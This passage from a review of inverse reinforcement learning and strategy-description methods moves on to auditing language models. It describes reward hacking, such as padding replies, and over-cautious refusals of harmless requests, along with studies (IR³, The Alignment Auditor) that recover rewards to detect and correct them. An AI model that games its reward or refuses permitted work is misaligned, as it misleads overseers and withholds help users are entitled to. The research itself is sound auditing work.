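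All seven tactics are worse than a random move when evaluated with Stockfish, but five are better than a random move when evaluated with Maia. Krishnan and Martens conclude that the tactics resemble a beginner's play.

This conclusion is shaky because the comparison with random moves is unfair. The formula adds up the errors of all the suggestions instead of averaging them, so a tactic that suggests three moves, each as bad as a random one, would have 2.13 times the divergence of a single random move. The random baseline also covers every position, whereas forks and skewers occur only in positions where the king is exposed and one bad move may be very damaging. A fairer baseline would choose the same number of random moves in the same positions.

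The coverage figures are easier to interpret. A rule that applies in 96 per cent of positions does little to help a player decide when to use it, and one that almost never applies is hardly worth learning. Even a good set of tactics would offer no advice in some positions and conflicting advice in others, so players would also need a rule for choosing between tactics. In AI-Interpret's flowcharts, by contrast, if no click satisfies the formula, the player should stop clicking and climb.

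In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm to learn tactics from a record of play. (The paper cites nothing later than 2023, so the work is probably older than its date suggests.) The algorithm treats beginners' moves as positive examples and other moves as negative examples. It learned from 1,297 positions, and the researchers tested the resulting rules on another 100. They report that the rules imitate beginners better than random moves do, but show this mainly with histograms and give no overall accuracy.

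In a second part of the paper, they train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 50,000 existing programs so that it can write short programs for an agent that moves around a grid. Its best programs earned at least as much reward as those of an earlier method on five of six tasks. It had to try only 28 to 63 programs per task, while the earlier method tried between 295 and 30,278. Since these programs only have to earn a high reward, they are strategies for a task and not descriptions of an observed agent. Krishnan and colleagues point out that researchers have studied how to compute such strategies much more than whether players understand them, and they also leave that question to future work.

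### Strategies that unfold over time

*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) describes how agents fight battles in StarCraft II, a war game in which two sides move many units at once. It covers one agent trained with RL and another that follows hand-written rules. The agents' main goal is to capture the enemy's command centre, and the best way to do it depends on the size of the forces, barriers, and whether enemy reinforcements arrive.

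As in AI-Interpret, the record consists of true-or-false features, such as whether a group of units is retreating, but each cluster contains whole battles rather than single choices. To compare two battles, the method counts how often each feature is true, giving more weight to early occurrences, and measures which actions tend to follow others. Two battles with the same number of attacks and the same number of retreats can therefore end up in different clusters if the agent attacks first in one and retreats first in the other.

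The method then searches for a temporal logic formula to describe each cluster. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, a formula might mean that the agent keeps its distance until its opponent's reinforcements have arrived. The search uses the principle of maximum entropy, as do the specification methods of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues.

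Trained agents rarely follow such a rule without exception. If an agent keeps its distance in 19 of the 20 steps before the reinforcements arrive, the strict formula is false. Sequeira and colleagues therefore add a minimum rate to the formula. For example, "the agent keeps its distance at least 90 per cent of the time until the reinforcements arrive" would be true of this battle. The researchers report that the clusters showed distinct strategies and that the formulas captured important aspects of them.

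They also argue that temporal logic has advantages over a reward function or a policy network, because a formula can be put into brief sentences, transferred to another environment and combined with other formulas. The sentences are readable if the features have clear names. The argument about transfer is weaker, because a strategy can stop working in a new environment. For example, keeping your distance until reinforcements arrive is a bad strategy in a battle where none are coming.

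Temporal logic can express goals as well as strategies, so a formula written in it does not necessarily describe a strategy. For example, "eventually capture the command centre" specifies a goal but not how the agent will achieve it.

### Objections to strategy descriptions

All these methods depend on a hand-written vocabulary and can't describe anything it leaves out. Human-Interpret, for example, missed one of the three most common strategies in the catalogue, which was to stop after finding the second-highest reward twice in a row. People used this strategy in about 6 per cent of rounds. The DSL had more than 14,000 conditions, but none referred to the second-highest reward, and nothing in the five output sentences showed that a strategy was missing.

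Weighted-sum rewards in IRL have the same weakness. Skirzyński and colleagues propose improving the DSL in rounds, adding conditions whenever a comparison with a manual analysis reveals a gap. That would work for the planning game, where a catalogue exists. For a new task, the researcher would have to examine the behaviour that the formulas fail to describe, and so would still do some of the manual work that the method was meant to save.

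A more serious objection is that a simple description may leave out the behaviour that matters most. AI-Interpret ignores small clusters from the start and may drop larger ones later. If an agent did something dangerous in one choice out of a hundred, and those choices formed their own cluster, they would fall below the 2.5 per cent limit and the formula would not have to cover them. The check on returns might not catch the omission, because a formula can achieve 70 per cent of the original return, or even all of it, without reproducing rare actions.

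Dropping data can also change which strategy the remaining data appear to show. The one false strategy in Human-Interpret's output was to open all the end nodes, with neighbours opened together. It closely resembled a strategy in the catalogue but lacked the rule for stopping early. The researchers think the algorithm had discarded the choices that showed people stopping, because the DSL could not describe them.

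These omissions are desirable in a teaching aid, since a learner is better off with a simple rule that usually works, but they are not acceptable in an audit of an agent. An auditor could reduce the risk by running the finished formula on all the original demonstrations and listing every choice it gets wrong. The minimum rate in Sequeira and colleagues' formulas also helps, because it at least shows the reader that there are exceptions.

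Finally, a formula that matches an agent's choices may not be the procedure that the agent uses. In the monkey game, for example, the computer following the optimal policy finds the value of each possible click and picks the best, without using the flowchart's questions.

Records of clicks show what a person looked at and in what order, so they are better evidence of the person's procedure than records of final decisions, but they don't show why the person stopped. In the game with rewards of up to 48, one player may stop because she has found the highest possible reward, and another because he is satisfied with anything above 30. The only end-node rewards are −48, −24, 24 and 48, so both stop at the first 48, and "until a 48 appears" fits both players equally well. If the end-node rewards were −96, −48, 48 and 96 instead, he would still stop at a 48, but she would keep looking for a 96.

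## Which description better predicts what an agent will do?

Predicting an agent's next action is one of the few tasks that let us directly compare a reward function with a strategy description. An observer using a reward function has to plan to make the prediction, while a strategy description already gives the steps to follow.

Few researchers have compared inferred rewards with interpretable descriptions of strategy on the same agents. One study that did so found that Interpole predicted doctors' decisions to order scans only slightly better than reward-based methods. Less direct evidence suggests that a goal predicts behavior better when the observer can identify it and plan a route to it. Rules and programs seem to predict better when the agent follows a routine, or when the observer doesn't know how actions change the world.

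### What people infer from examples

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) reverses the usual roles in IRL by having people infer a robot's reward function from examples of behaviour that the robot shows them. Some examples are much more useful than others. If a self-driving car stays behind a slow lorry when there is a narrow gap in the next lane, this suggests that its reward function favours safety over speed. Seeing the car keep to its lane on an empty road wouldn't help people infer this, because a car that favoured speed would do the same.

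To choose good examples, the robot needs a model of how people learn from them. An exact IRL learner would reject every reward function under which the car's behaviour was not optimal. Huang and colleagues expected people to be less exact, so they defined several models of approximate inference and tested the examples each one selected. Participants saw the examples and then predicted what the car would do in new situations. Examples from some of the models improved their predictions. But in the journal version, Huang, Held and colleagues (2019) concluded that the choice of model was crucial and that their candidates did not fully capture how people extrapolate.

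Instead of inferring a reward, people may expect the agent to do what it did in the most similar situation they have seen, which is a form of imitation learning. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) compared an imitation model with maximum entropy IRL in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. The imitation model links similar states and spreads the known actions along the links. For example, if a new patient's only links are to a patient who received a drug, with a similarity of 0.9, and to one who did not, with a similarity of 0.3, the model gives the drug a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent.

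The experiment with people had two tasks. In one, an agent moved around a nine-by-nine grid with tiles of five colours, worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100. In the other, an agent chose one, both or neither of two drugs for simulated HIV patients, based on six blood measurements. For each task, one algorithm picked examples from which the IRL model could reconstruct the agent's policy, and another picked examples that suited the imitation model. Each of the 147 participants saw one set of examples and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table gives the accuracy of both models and of the participants on these states.

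| Task | Examples chosen for | IRL model | Imitation model | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | IRL | 78% | 33% | 33% | 25% |
| HIV | Imitation | 33% | 67% | 45% | 25% |
| Grid | IRL | 100% | 11% | 37% | 20% |
| Grid | Imitation | 22% | 78% | 38% | 20% |

Participants also explained how they had made their predictions. In the HIV task, 78 per cent described comparing the new patient with similar ones, and only one person described anything like a goal. The examples chosen for imitation helped participants significantly more in this task. In the grid task, 27 per cent described a goal, such as reaching a blue square by the simplest path, 15 per cent described looking for similar cases, and the rest gave explanations too vague to classify. The choice of examples made no difference in the grid task.

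The 20 people who described a goal in the grid task predicted 66 per cent of actions correctly, compared with 27 per cent for the 11 who described similar cases. But the participants chose their own methods and reported them afterwards, so those who studied the examples carefully might have been more likely both to notice the goal and to answer correctly. The instructions had also told everyone that the agent navigated only by tile colour.

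The agents in the HIV and grid tasks were both optimising a reward. But to predict the HIV agent's actions from its goal, participants would have needed to know how each drug changes six measurements over time, whereas on the grid anyone can see which way leads to a blue square. In simulations without people, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019), a companion paper, also found that imitation was more accurate for HIV treatment and IRL for the grid. Imitation was more accurate on a small version of Pac-Man as well.

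Neither model predicts people's answers well. Some participants thought the agent wanted to reach the centre of the screen, which had nothing to do with its reward, and others matched the shapes of the bar charts showing the blood measurements. Lage and colleagues suggest letting people help choose the examples, since people differ in their methods even on the same task.

### What observers say about a learning agent

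In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), nine participants watched videos of an RL agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and described what they saw in their own words. The researchers sorted the remarks into themes and counted 50 about how the agent made decisions, 36 about what it knew, 23 about its goals and 18 about how it learnt.

These observers therefore talked roughly twice as often about how the agent chose as about what it wanted. The wording of the questions may have contributed, since one was about what was going on "in the brain of the agent". The four counts add up to only 127, although the researchers isolated 264 statements. Some of the goals the observers inferred were wrong. For example, one inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, but its reward contained nothing about safety.

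In a follow-up, 34 people watched a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushed a box of medicine across a table. Although the researchers explained the rewards beforehand, participants still rated knowledge, decision-making and learning, as well as goals, as relevant to what they saw. The follow-up can't show which theme comes to mind first, because participants had to answer a question about each of the four after every video. Participants didn't predict the agent's next move in either study, so we don't know whether remarks about decision-making would have helped them do so more than remarks about goals.

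### Predicting behaviour with programs

Much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, argue that we can predict such behaviour without working out what the person wants. Their system, ROTE ("Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables"), works as follows:

1. A language model reads a record of what an agent saw and did, and writes 30 short Python programs that might have produced it.
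2. ROTE runs each program on the recorded situations and compares its choices with the agent's. It asks for a replacement if a program gets none of 20 actions right.
3. It gives each program a weight that depends on how well the program fits and how probable it was to begin with.
4. To predict the next action, it runs the programs on the current situation and takes a weighted vote.

ROTE calculates the weights in the same way as Bayesian IRL, but with programs in place of reward functions. The prior is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text. The action a program chooses gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share the remaining ε. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, each correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. A program that gets three more actions right than another is favoured by 45³, or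 about 91,000 to 1, before accounting for the prior. Since a program chooses actions directly, ROTE doesn't need to assume a planner.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on two kinds of task. In a grid world with coloured blocks, the agents were ten hand-written programs and ten people. In a household simulator, the agents were language models doing chores, and ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next.

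They compared ROTE with behavioural cloning, a language model that predicted actions directly, and AutoToM. AutoToM has a language model propose possible goals and beliefs for the agent, then calculates which of them best explain the agent's actions, assuming it plans sensibly. None of these methods is an IRL method, but AutoToM is the closest to one. The table shows each method's best result across several language models and settings. The last column shows the accuracy of choosing actions uniformly at random.

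| Agents | Prediction | ROTE | Language model alone | AutoToM | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written programs | Several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| People | Several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Language models doing chores | Next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

ROTE also did significantly better than behavioural cloning in all three cases. But AutoToM did no better than guessing in two of them, and with two of the three language models it scored exactly zero everywhere, which suggests it failed to produce usable answers with such small models. ROTE beat this version of goal inference, but that is a much weaker result than showing that programs predict better than goals.

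The grid tasks also favoured programs. Seven of the ten scripts are patrols or cycles that follow simple rules, such as moving left to the wall and then right to the opposite wall. An agent on this patrol crosses the same square in both directions. As with the two doors, a reward can't explain this unless the state also records what happened earlier, in this case which way the agent was going, whereas a program can store the direction in a variable.

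The human data should be interpreted with similar care. The ten people were acting out the ten scripts as they understood them, so it is not surprising that scripts described their behaviour. Another 25 people watched some of these recordings and predicted the next five actions. ROTE was about as accurate as they were, although they had seen three extra recordings of the same agent that ROTE had not. ROTE did better on repetitive tasks, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. People did better on tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, but also on a clockwise patrol.

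To test generalisation, the researchers gave ROTE 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour, then moved the agent to a new layout. With its programs and weights unchanged, ROTE predicted the agent's next ten actions. It was less accurate than in the original layout but still significantly better than the other methods. Transfer to new environments is supposed to be a strength of reward functions, and this result shows that programs can transfer too. It probably helps that the rules refer to walls and blocks, which every layout contains, since a program that encoded a fixed route would not have transferred.

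Once ROTE has its programs, predicting many steps ahead takes little computation, whereas the other methods based on language models must generate new text for every step. The programs are less impressive as explanations. Jha and colleagues print two examples. One picks up a block if the agent is standing on it and otherwise moves in a random available direction. The other, from the household simulator, explores whenever exploring is possible. A reader would learn little from either about what the agent is trying to do, and ROTE's predictions depend on the programs' combined vote, which is harder to read than any one program.

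### Reconstructing a hidden policy

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which a language model has to submit one program that reproduces a hidden policy. The benchmark contains 75 policies for five games, including poker, a snake game and a battle between robot tanks. The policies range from 29 to 443 lines of code, and other language models wrote them for programming tournaments.

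In each of five rounds, the language model under test watches the hidden policy play 20 opponents. It can also write up to five opponents of its own as experiments. For example, it can write a snake that avoids danger for as long as possible, so that the hidden policy faces a wider variety of positions. At the end of each round, it revises its program.

Rahmani and colleagues measure the distance between the two programs' actions in the same states, from 0 for identical to 1. Similar actions have a small distance. In poker, betting 90 chips instead of 100 is a much smaller error than folding. The headline score compares the best reconstruction with a simple starter program:

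share of gap closed = 1 − (best distance ÷ starter's distance)

If the starter's distance is 0.5 and the best reconstruction's is 0.15, the model has closed 70 per cent of the gap.

Across twelve language models, the share ranged from 34 per cent for GPT-oss-120b to 72 per cent for GPT-5. One setting of GPT-5.5 reproduced seven of the 75 policies almost perfectly. The scores also depend on how the model is run. GPT-5.5's average distance fell from 0.15 to 0.08 when the researchers gave it different software to work in and more time to reason.

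The headline score also overstates the models' performance, because it uses the best of the five rounds. Depending on the model, between 16 and 55 per cent of the final programs were worse than an earlier version. Rahmani and colleagues state that all the models did substantially better than a baseline that draws five other policies at random from the pool. This is true on average but not in RoboCode, the tank game, where the random policies had an average distance of 0.10 and three of the four models with detailed results in the paper had distances between 0.16 and 0.19.

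Experiments helped only modestly. GPT-5's average distance was 0.15 with experiments and 0.16 when it only watched. DeepSeek v4 Pro improved more, from 0.26 to 0.20, but two other models did not improve on average. Stronger models designed experiments to answer a specific question, whereas GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing.

Rahmani and colleagues also tried a method modelled on ROTE. This version generated five programs after a single round and used Bayesian weights to choose among them. GPT-5's distance with it was 0.23. Because it had far fewer programs than ROTE and much less data than the main method, the result is better evidence that repeated revision helps than it is evidence against ROTE.

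RevengeBench does not include a reward-based method for comparison, but it shows what a reward function can leave out. All 15 hidden poker policies were written to win the same kind of game, so knowing that goal would not help anyone tell them apart, let alone predict the size of a bet. In one run on the snake game, GPT-5 inferred that the hidden policy rules out unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food, and moves vertically if two moves are equally good. A penalty for dying would explain the first rule and a reward for eating would explain the second, but no reward for eating or surviving can predict which move the snake takes when two really are equally good.

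A recovered program can help a player beat the original policy even when it doesn't reconstruct that policy exactly. In a separate tournament, five language models had to write a program that beat a hidden policy. They won more often with a reconstruction of the policy than with only the rules of the game, and most often with its actual source code. Weaker models gained the most.

These results come from favourable conditions. The hidden policies are programs, so code can describe them perfectly, and they don't adapt or try to conceal what they are doing. Rahmani and colleagues also warn that their measure averages over the states that occur in play, so a reconstruction could score well and still be wrong in a rare but important state.

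### Can a reward function identify a strategy?

*Learning strategies in table tennis using inverse reinforcement learning* (Mülling et al., 2014) estimates rewards from recorded matches between players of different skill levels. The reward function includes winning the point and features of how a player returns the ball, such as where it lands. The estimated rewards were enough to distinguish an expert from less skilled players and to separate players with different styles.

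If the features have names, the weights describe part of a strategy. Suppose a player has a large weight on landing the ball far from her opponent. A reader could use this to predict where she will aim in a new rally, and could try the same thing. Landing the ball far away is a goal for a single stroke but a means of winning the match, so a reward for it also describes a way to win. The weight doesn't describe how she judges where her opponent will be, or how she chooses a stroke in a fraction of a second.

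*Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (Rucker, Adams et al., 2021) tested whether inferred rewards can reveal which of three known strategies a team is using. The researchers simulated 36 battles in a combat game. The red team always attacked head-on, while the blue team made a direct assault in 12 battles, tried to outflank red in 13 and fell back in 11. For each battle, the researchers used a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to fit a reward function to the blue team's movements, based on distances and angles between the surviving players.

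They then trained a classifier to name the strategy, testing it on each battle after training on the other 35. It was right in 26 of the 36 battles (72 per cent) when it used the reward functions and in 22 (61 per cent) when it used a summary of the states that the blue players had visited. Always answering "flank" would have been right 36 per cent of the time. The reward functions therefore contained information about the strategy, but their advantage over the summary was only four battles, which could easily be chance.

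The researchers also grouped the reward functions without using the strategy labels. One group contained 82 per cent of the retreats, and another contained 80 per cent of the assaults and flanking moves, which the method could not tell apart. The third group consisted of the seven battles in which the teams started very close together. Those battles were chaotic, and many players died before they could carry out any plan. The rewards in this group reflected the starting positions more than the strategy.

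Rucker and colleagues' results support the claim that the reward functions for different strategies differ consistently enough for a classifier to tell them apart. This is a weaker claim than that the reward function represents the strategy, which is how they treat it. A person had to supply the names "assault", "flank" and "fall back". Each reward function is a sum of similarities to many recorded states, so it has no short list of weights that a reader could turn into one of those names. Its features also exclude much of what a commander would want to know. For example, a reward based on distances and angles could not express a rule that the blue team retreats only after losing half its players.

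Unlike a label, a reward function can generate behaviour. Rucker and colleagues replaced one player in a recorded battle with a policy trained on the learned reward. The policy's path followed the original player's at first but diverged towards the end. The researchers attribute the divergence to the small amount of training data and give no measure of how close the two paths were.

### Goal or mechanism?

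The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that we can describe the same system by its goals and beliefs or by its mechanism. We usually find goals more helpful for animals and mechanisms more helpful for planets. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone. The paper describes an "agent" by the function it optimises and a "device" by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. It illustrates the method with objects moving around a small grid.

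For example, suppose an object starts at the left edge of a ten-by-ten grid and moves right nine times, to the right edge. If the object is an agent that always takes a shortest path to its goal, and each of the 100 squares is equally likely to be that goal, the probability of these moves is about 1 in 100. Almost all of that probability comes from the case where the final square is the goal. If the object is instead a device with an arbitrary move stored for each square, the probability is 1 in 4⁹, or about 1 in 262,000. The moves therefore support the goal description about 2,600 times as strongly as the mechanical description.

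The answer changes if the observer considers simpler mechanisms. Suppose half the prior probability for devices is split equally among four rules of the form "always move in this direction". "Always move right" then has a prior of 1 in 8 and predicts every step, which makes the mechanism about 12 times as well supported as the goal. The result therefore depends on which goals and mechanisms the observer treats as simple, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners and rewards leads us to expect.

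Changing the layout can reduce this dependence, as moving the exit did in the corridor. If we put a wall in the way, an object with a goal will go round it, while one that always moves right will keep pushing against it. A description of the agent's goal predicts better when the agent reaches the same result by different routes, but if it repeats the same actions whatever the result, a description of its mechanism is the better predictor.

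Many agents pursue a goal in some of their behavior and follow a fixed rule in the rest. The snake that GPT-5 studied changes its route whenever the food moves, which we can predict from a goal. It also turns vertically at every tie, which we can predict only from a rule. A method that must use one description for the whole agent would get one of these behaviors wrong.

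## What have these methods shown about language models?

Researchers can treat a language model as an agent whose state is a prompt and whose action is its reply. Sapora and colleagues used a language model to write reward functions for other agents, but several groups have tried to infer the reward behind a language model's replies. Developers often train language models to maximise a reward, and experimenters who know that reward can compare it with the inferred one, which gives them an advantage over researchers who study doctors or taxi drivers.

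### Training on human preferences

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each reply a number, to predict these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

This is the softmax rule for a choice between two replies. RL then adjusts the language model to maximise

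average R(reply) − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for its replies have moved from those of the original model. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to get a high reward.

Even with the penalty, a model can learn to get a high reward without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, if people tended to pick longer answers, the model may learn to pad its replies. The reward model is hard to interpret because it is a neural network, and outsiders rarely have access to it. An auditor who could recover the objective from the finished model's replies would not need the reward model or the training records.

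### A reward for avoiding toxic text

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested inverse reinforcement learning on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The true reward, which they tried to recover, came from a toxicity classifier instead of human judges and was higher for less toxic text. They used a margin method, which looks for a reward function that scores non-toxic text higher than toxic text. This function is a weighted sum of the base model's internal activations. They describe the weights as readable, but the activations have no names.

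The test of the recovered rewards used 500 sentences, half of them labelled toxic. The table compares the accuracy given in the main text with the results in an appendix, and its last column shows the accuracy implied by those results.

| Model | Accuracy, main text | Toxic texts caught | Non-toxic texts passed | Accuracy implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 84.2% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 74.6% |
| 410M | 88.5% | 95.2% | 74.0% | 84.6% |

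The two sets of figures don't agree, and the abstract gives a third figure, "up to 85%". According to the appendix, the smaller model's reward missed half the toxic texts.

Accuracy on these labels is also a poor measure of recovery, because the auditor wants the reward that trained the model, mistakes included. The 410M model's recovered reward agreed with the true reward model on only 72 per cent of the test texts. On another 14.6 per cent, it matched the label when the true reward model did not, which raises its accuracy as a toxicity detector even though it failed to reproduce the true reward model's judgement.

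The good results also depend on ideal demonstrations. Joselowitz and colleagues drew their training pairs from 1,500 labelled sentences and say they intended to learn from perfect demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a model whose toxicity RLHF had barely reduced, the 70M model's recovered reward classified every test text as non-toxic. They suggest using such failures to detect poor training.

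The recovered rewards are also wrong for some individual sentences. One sentence was an order to stop changing a Wikipedia page, ending with an insult. Removing the insult raised the true reward from 1.28 to 4.13. The 70M model's recovered reward barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.39. The 410M model's rose from −8.74 to −2.27, which still classified the sentence as toxic.

The recovered rewards did better as training signals. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the 70M model's probability of toxicity fell from 12.4 per cent before RLHF to 6.7 per cent after training on the true reward and 6.2 per cent after training on the recovered one. For the 410M model, it fell from 23.7 per cent to 22.2 and 22.3 per cent respectively. Because even the true reward had little effect on the larger model, the recovered reward's similar result there is only weak evidence that it is a good training signal.

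Joselowitz and colleagues also found that the reward was not unique. They saved a reward model after each of 60 passes through the training procedure. Eight of these models had similarly high F1 scores (above 0.80 on this combined measure of precision and recall) but gave different rewards to the same texts. Some mainly penalised toxic text, and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Part of this variation may be harmless rescaling.

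They see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. That is reasonable for training another model, but an auditor is trying to find out what the existing model was trained to do, and choosing the most convenient reward would not answer that question.

### Putting a range on the reward

The same research group addressed this problem with Bayesian IRL in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each weight in the reward function. They give the weights a prior centred on zero, then update it using pairs of replies to the same prompt, one from the model before RLHF and one from after. The update assumes that the later reply is better, but allows for noise through the Bradley–Terry formula. They divide the data into five rounds and use each round's posterior as the prior for the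 next.

The models tested had up to 8 billion parameters. For toxicity, the recovered reward ranked the two replies correctly 75.2 per cent of the time for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. For models trained to be helpful instead, the figures were 72.5 and 72.9 per cent.

Bou and colleagues measure the width of the posterior by adding the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, this total was −196 with one round and −897 with five, while accuracy hardly changed (76.0 and 75.2 per cent). They conclude that the five rounds made the reward much more identifiable. But if there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's hidden states, the typical standard deviation was only about 16 per cent smaller with five rounds. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same posterior whether the data arrived together or in five parts, so if both versions used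 the same data, the difference must come from the approximation.

That approximation treats the weights as independent, which can make it overconfident, so a narrower posterior does not prove that the ambiguity has gone. If the commuter's record grew but time and toll still always changed together, the approximation would give narrower and narrower ranges for both weights, even though her dislike of tolls would remain unknown.

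The ranges are more useful for detecting unfamiliar text. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested which measure best identified the resulting replies, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect separation. The variance of the reward scored 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the average reward and 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier. The variance also correlated at 0.989 with distance from the training data. The mathematics almost guarantees this correlation, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as its features move away from their averages. An auditor can use the variance to recognize unusual texts for which the reward shouldn't be trusted, but it doesn't show that the reward is right for ordinary ones.

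Bou and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to retrain the original model. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became less toxic at about the same rate as a model trained on the true reward. Training on a recovered reward can expose faults in the reward that are hard to see from its scores on existing replies.

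Another approach concentrates on the hardest comparisons. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) looks for pairs of replies that the current reward function ranks wrongly or nearly equally, then requires the function to score the better reply higher by a larger margin. The paper reports that later training with the resulting rewards reduced toxicity more than training with rewards from standard IRL.

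They also prove that the extra requirements shrink the set of possible reward functions, but this hardly narrows down which replies the model favours. Suppose a reward function scores the better reply 0.1 higher than the worse one, and the method requires a gap of 1. Multiplying the function by ten satisfies the requirement without changing any ranking. If the pair was already in the data, the new requirement therefore rules out only rankings that treat the two replies as equal.

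### Finding the features behind reward hacking

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) go further in *IR³* (Interpretable Reward Reconstruction and Rectification) by breaking the recovered reward into parts that a person can read. The method needs the model's replies from before and after RLHF, but not the original reward model.

Its first stage, contrastive IRL, is a version of maximum entropy IRL that measures reward relative to the original model. If RLHF fully optimises its objective, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(R/β). Suppose a model gave a polite reply 10 per cent of the time and a blunt one 90 per cent before training, and gives each half the time afterwards. The odds of the polite reply have risen ninefold, so its reward must exceed the blunt reply's by β × ln 9, or about 2.2β.

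It is impractical to calculate such probabilities for every possible reply. Beigi and colleagues instead show a neural network one reply from the trained model and four from the original, and train it to pick out the first:

P(reply i is from the trained model) = exp(Rᵢ)/Σ exp(Rⱼ)

If the network gives the trained model's reply a score of 2 and the others 0, it assigns that reply a 65 per cent probability of being the right answer. The scores that give the best predictions are the rewards, in units of β.

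Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several reward functions can induce the same policy. In their method, adding a constant to the rewards of all replies to one prompt leaves the policy unchanged, so the recovered reward can be used to compare replies to the same prompt but not replies to different prompts. They say they need only a reward that faithfully explains the change in behaviour, not the exact one used in training. But if training stopped early or had side effects, the recovered reward would reflect those too. It also leaves out any preference the original model already had, unless training changed the strength of that preference.

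They tested the method with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the true and recovered rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, although they claim in the introduction that it was at least 0.89 in every case. The two rewards agreed on 84 to 88 per cent of comparisons. When they trained the original model on the recovered reward, GPT-4 preferred its replies to those of the first trained model 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean the two models were equally good. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, reproduced the behaviour slightly better, but it doesn't produce a reward network that an auditor can inspect.

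The second stage uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a long list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The last step of the reward network is a weighted sum, so the reward can be written in the same way:

R = c + ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + …

where fᵢ is the strength of a feature in the reply and ωᵢ is its effect on the reward. To name a feature, Beigi and colleagues collect the 100 passages that activate it most and ask GPT-4o what they have in common. They do this for the features that the next stage flags.

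That stage compares each feature's average contribution to the reward in known examples of reward hacking with its usual contribution. Suppose a feature for repeating the question usually adds 0.2 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but adds 0.5 in the hacked examples. The difference is three standard deviations. The method flags any feature that increases the reward and is more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution, so it would flag this one. A feature for answering the question might add more in total but wouldn't be flagged if it added about as much as usual.

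In models that wrote overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features in four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. In models that were too cautious, it flagged 19 features for refusals, hedging and phrases about safety. Beigi and colleagues say the method found these patterns without anyone specifying them in advance, but it needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to apply to hacking that nobody has anticipated.

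The flagged part of the reward scored 0.86 to 0.91 at distinguishing hacked replies from others, on the same 0.5 to 1 scale as before. The original reward scored 0.68 to 0.72, and simple rules, such as checking length, scored 0.58 to 0.79. The precision of more than 90 per cent claimed in the abstract does not appear in any table.

They then retrained the models in four ways. The table compares these with training on the original reward and with two existing remedies. The last column shows how often a model's replies beat a baseline's when both were the same length.

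| Training | Refuses harmless requests | Refuses harmful requests | Wins at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 23.4% | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| Penalty for length | 16.8% | 89.0% | 56.2% |
| InfoRM, a more selective reward model | 14.5% | 90.5% | Not given |
| Flagged features removed | 10.8% | 90.8% | 63.5% |
| Flagged features penalised | 8.2% | 91.2% | 67.2% |
| Flagged features capped | 8.8% | 90.9% | 68.5% |
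| Training on the model's own cleanest replies | 11.5% | 90.2% | 71.8% |

Changing the flagged features had the expected effect on behaviour, which is the strongest evidence for the method. This shows that the features are useful controls for training, but not that the language model itself represents or uses them, since they come from a separate network trained on its replies. Beigi and colleagues did not test whether people could use the feature names to predict a reply.

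### Trade-offs in polite speech

In IR³, researchers first recover a reward and then try to name the goals in it. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with named goals from a model of how people speak. In its test, somebody has baked a cake, written a poem or given a presentation and asks a speaker for an opinion. The language model is given the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies, such as "terrible" or "not amazing".

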